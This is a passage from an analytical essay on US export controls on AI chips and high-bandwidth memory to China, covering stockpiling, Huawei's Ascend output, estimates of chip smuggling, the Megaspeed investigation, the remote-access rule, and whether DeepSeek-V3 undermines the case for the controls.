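Seven million stacks is a lot for one month. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025. Even at eight stacks per chip, Nvidia would have used only 3 million a month. Samsung could hardly have made more than twice that many for China in December 2024, so if the figure is right, most of the memory must have come from existing stock. The total of 13 million is easier to believe because Epoch AI uses it too, although its estimate may not be independent. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found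 Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which confirms where the memory came from but not how much Huawei had.

A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025. The stockpile greatly weakened the rule in its first year.

In the rule's defence, Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* noted that no Chinese company could make HBM2E at the time, so a stockpile could only postpone the shortage. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. AI Frontiers acknowledged that moving faster would have left less time to win allies' support. That might justify the months of negotiation, but it doesn't explain the four weeks BIS allowed after the announcement. The direct product rule already gave BIS authority over Samsung's sales, and in October 2022 BIS had allowed only two weeks for chips.

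### Why BIS did not list CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, was the company most likely to make a substitute for Korean HBM, but BIS left it off the Entity List. AI Frontiers attributed this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China. The US government put CXMT on a narrower list that only stops the Pentagon from doing business with it.

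Rhodium Group thought CXMT was omitted because the administration expected the new equipment limits, particularly those on etching tools, to be enough. These limits apply throughout China, so they also cover the packaging companies that could stack memory for CXMT. Patel and colleagues wanted CXMT listed immediately, but agreed that controls on CXMT alone would fail because it could outsource critical steps.

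But CXMT had been stockpiling too. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, it probably had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Japanese suppliers could also still sell it advanced machines for making through-silicon vias. BIS's bet depended on Japan adopting matching controls. Listing CXMT would have made it harder for the company to buy American machines in the meantime.

### TSMC's chips for Huawei

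Huawei also had a stockpile of processors. The first Trump administration had barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs in 2020, but according to Patel and colleagues, Huawei still obtained from TSMC more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after one of the diverted dies was discovered, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

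A 910C contains two dies, and the older 910B contains one. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would require roughly 2 million dies in total. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied both years' chips, so Huawei's output in that period is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

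In its next rule for chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that the October 2023 check on designs with more than 50 billion transistors was not enough. A chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits. A customer could also misstate the chip's performance, or have a different company package the dies into a more powerful product after they left the factory.

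The new rule took effect in January 2025 and required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted. They can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip's transistor count is low enough. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. Other designers from Taiwan and allied countries qualify if they give the factory information about themselves and their chips, which the factory passes on to BIS. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the options for designers outside these groups, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

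### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. Patel and colleagues give about the same figure and reject a reported 200,000 as far too low. Forecasts for 2026 vary much more. Patel and colleagues expected there to be enough Chinese-made HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips across all Ascend models, which it breaks down by the source of their memory.

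| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The 2024 stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but the table shows how Huawei could increase production despite the controls. Half of its chips use no HBM, and without them output would have fallen slightly from 2025. Patel and colleagues had predicted a fall and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei built a chip that uses it.

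The 950PR reads 1,600 GB a second from memory, half the 910C's rate. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads. Writing the answer word by word needs much more bandwidth, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage. The memory controls therefore made Huawei's chips more specialised as well as scarcer.

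Counting chips also overstates Huawei's position, because each Huawei chip is less powerful than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 production is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

### CXMT's progress

In late 2024 CXMT had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, six to eight years after the Korean companies, according to Wang. By October 2025 it had reportedly delivered samples of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, to Huawei, and DIGITIMES reported that large-scale production would follow in 2026. In April 2026, Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* cited Korean reports of a delay.

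CXMT later began making small quantities of HBM3E, a faster version, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Investor. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, were testing it, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027. But in late November 2026, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping own-brand HBM without naming the manufacturer. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

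Lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon, could hold CXMT back later. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that CXMT can probably make a few more generations of DRAM with older machines, as Micron did. After that, it would need the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot import.

### Memory or chip fabrication

Memory currently limits China's output of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would need only a small share of its advanced capacity to make more than a million dies for Huawei's Ascend processors. SMIC does have manufacturing problems. JP Morgan estimated that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, against about three at TSMC for similar technology, as Tom's Hardware reported, and SMIC also gets fewer working dies from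 each wafer. Chinese negotiators also seem to see memory as the bottleneck, since in 2025 trade talks with the United States they asked for looser HBM controls but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Epoch AI expects this to change by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times to 9 times. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's, so Huawei would increasingly have enough memory but weaker processors to use it with.

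### Lower output and faster substitution

Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026 instead of 300,000. The 2025 estimate is plausible, but the 2026 one looks inflated. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million HBM stacks, more than Nvidia would have used in 2025 if each of its chips had eight. HBM was scarce worldwide, so Huawei would have had trouble buying that much even without controls. China's memory shortage is also partly a result of its companies' earlier decisions not to invest in HBM.

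There is also good evidence for substitution, which Jensen Huang had warned about. Rhodium Group wrote in December 2024 that US controls had so far accelerated China's campaign to build its own supply chain. Sales at China's five largest public makers of front-end chipmaking equipment had grown at an annual rate of at least 30 per cent for nine consecutive quarters. Huawei went from buying almost no such equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

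By June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. But market share is a weak measure of substitution, because Chinese companies' share rises when Nvidia leaves even if they make no more chips. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's software to improve as more Chinese developers have to use it.

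The evidence therefore supports the view that the controls both reduced the number of good chips China could make in 2025 and 2026 and gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers. Which effect matters more depends on the goal of the controls. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 is equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, so the United States would keep the large lead that Jake Sullivan wanted. But Huawei's output would still be at least thirteen times what it was in 2026, and probably far more than the Chinese military would need for weapons design.

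## How well the controls held

The controls could have succeeded by keeping restricted chips out of China, leaving Chinese developers with less computing power, or putting Chinese AI further behind. They could achieve one of these without the others. Chinese developers could still be short of chips even if smugglers brought in a great many, and they could keep up despite a shortage if they used their chips well.

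### Estimates of smuggling

The main estimates cover different periods and use different units. They come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; the Financial Times; Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026); and *No Red Flags* (2026), a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman.

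| Source | Period | Amount smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips (median about 140,000) |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Over $1 billion worth of chips |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (median 660,000) |
| Nanos and colleagues | To December 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The gigawatt figure is the electricity the chips need. The three months the Financial Times covered began in April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 and gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

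CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the other, a working cloud company in a third country orders directly from server makers and re-exports part of what it buys. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered those numbers unreliable.

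Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power was smuggled into China. For the first estimate, it added up the publicly alleged export cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

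The two results are close, but the evidence behind them is thin. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also based its model of the dealers on CNAS's earlier work, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, and no court has ruled on either.

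Nanos and colleagues relied partly on trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, but shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, a price that suggests AI servers.

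SemiAnalysis sells the supply-chain data behind this estimate, and some of its sources are private, but its figure is plausible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, an American AI supercomputer with 200,000 H100s and H200s, needs about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run a million chips. That number is within Epoch AI's range, which covers a period ending almost a year earlier.

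Even by the low estimates, restricted chips reached China despite the controls. The number that got in remains uncertain by a factor of five or more.

### Megaspeed and the 2026 hearings

According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

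McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drew on New York Times reporting to explain why Megaspeed looked suspicious. A new Singaporean entity became its owner in November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because Megaspeed was formally Singaporean.

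US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. McGuire wrote that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls did not stop suppliers from selling to Chinese companies inside the United States.

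Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told its chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found Huang's answers evasive. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The public does not know what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about the company. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show it (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Elizabeth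 Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had allowed the sales (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Too few inspectors

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to a proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). In fiscal year 2024, its officers made just over 1,400 checks on foreign buyers in 60 countries, covering every kind of controlled product. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. BIS (2025) told Congress that each enforcement agent in the United States was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

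In July 2026 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and its officials overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026). CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases.

Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026). Their paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends that inspectors check that machines run, and that BIS estimate a chip's location from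 how long it takes to answer a signal.

Without such checks, investigators discover diverted shipments late. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites several prosecutions in which investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. In one, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

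### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them. They could rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and send their data and code over the internet. The controls applied to shipments of chips, and these chips never entered China. BIS acknowledged the problem in its October 2023 rule and asked for public comments, but took three more years to restrict the practice.

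Epoch AI describes these rentals as generally permitted, subject to limits on use and on sanctioned customers, and leaves them out of its smuggling estimate. Their exact legal status is disputed, and Morrison Foerster called the government's recent assertions about earlier rentals "contestable".

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, counting linked data centres together. That is about 760 server-board H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.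 The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. Nanos and colleagues cited reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

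The rule closes the most obvious gap, but it depends on exporters and data centres knowing who their customers are, which was the problem with Megaspeed. Nanos and colleagues also noted that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Computing power and the gap between models

Despite the smuggling, China has far less computing power than the United States. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China 15 per cent, based on a dataset covering 10 to 20 per cent of the global total. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of that year was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had about 9 per cent of the world's computing power. The two methods are too different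 to show that China's share fell.

Without the smuggled chips, China's share would have been about 6 per cent. If the top of Epoch AI's range is right, the share was 12 or 13 per cent and most of China's computing power was smuggled. Legal H20 sales added about 220,000 H100-equivalents before the April 2025 ban, less than smuggling did. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers could use.

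The large gap in hardware does not appear to have produced an equally large gap between the best models. Epoch AI separately estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The company reported using 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster, and put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That estimate excludes earlier experiments and salaries.

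The model has 671 billion internal numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. Training takes roughly six operations per active number per fragment, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about eleven times the computation used for GPT-3. If all 671 billion of its parameters had been active for every token, the same training would have taken eighteen times as much computation as it did.

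Critics said the controls had failed, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained V3, a model close to the best American ones, on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Defenders replied that DeepSeek had bought the chips before BIS banned them in October 2023. This is very likely, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China only for several months before then. V3 is therefore good evidence against the 2022 limits, which BIS had already replaced, but weak evidence against the later ones. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the peak speed of its 2,048 H800s. A company that rented 2,048 H800s abroad today would be at almost three times the new remote-access threshold.

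Chip shortages also continued to affect DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made a stronger case against the later limits. It examined Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. The published code was consistent with this, since it used Nvidia's communication software, a number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a data-transfer feature found only in Nvidia's data-centre products. Tencent had saved computation by activating only part of the model at a time, and split the model across many chips to fit it into memory. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software can overcome any limit based on hardware.

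The paper's evidence shows that Chinese companies could train strong models on permitted chips, but not that the limits had no effect. The paper says the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak speed is only about 15 per cent of the H100's. It also compares Hunyuan-Large with other openly released models, not with the strongest closed American ones. American companies can use the same efficiency techniques on far more chips, so these techniques increase what China can do without removing the advantage of having more chips.

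### Separating the controls from everything else

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them. No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. American companies also greatly increased their spending on AI after 2022, which would have reduced China's share of computing power even if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

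Results from 2025 and 2026 reflect several policies, including some of China's own. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's last major chip rule, which would have required licences worldwide. It also reversed its own ban on H20 sales and opened the way to H200 sales. Chinese officials, meanwhile, discouraged companies from buying the H20.

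*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese and American software developers. Around major US policy announcements, developers' copies of public language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week for those associated with China, against 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The timing suggests that the controls encouraged both changes, but Jin and colleagues describe an association, not a proven effect. Other events at the time, such as the release of strong open models, could also have affected the two countries differently.

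### What participants and critics concluded

After leaving office, Sullivan admitted mistakes in the ChinaTalk interview *Jake Sullivan*. He said that the 2022 interconnect test "didn't make sense" and that officials "were learning as we went". He also accepted that by negotiating with allies instead of coercing them, the administration had let China buy more chipmaking equipment. But he defended the controls' limited scope, saying it had avoided the kind of retaliation that followed President Trump's 145 per cent tariffs.

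Raimondo sounded more doubtful about what controls could achieve. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that she had called trying to hold China back in the chip race a "fool's errand" and said investment at home mattered more. Her department had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory earlier that month, so she presumably still thought controls were of some use for gaining time.

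In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. This hurt Nvidia, but an effective ban would also reduce its sales. The decline is evidence against the policy only to the extent that Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's, and Huawei's limited output suggests that they have only partly done so so far.

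McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, blames enforcement more than the idea of restricting chips. He thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies, and wants investigators to establish how many chips went to each data centre in South-East Asia. Gupta and colleagues would expect better enforcement to achieve little, because they think software will keep making the limits less effective. The smuggling estimates support McGuire's view, since Chinese buyers would have had little reason to pay smugglers for so many restricted chips if software had made the permitted ones good enough.

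The Chinese government has responded by promoting open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents present open-source development partly as a way to depend less on foreign technology, and that American researchers work with Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do.
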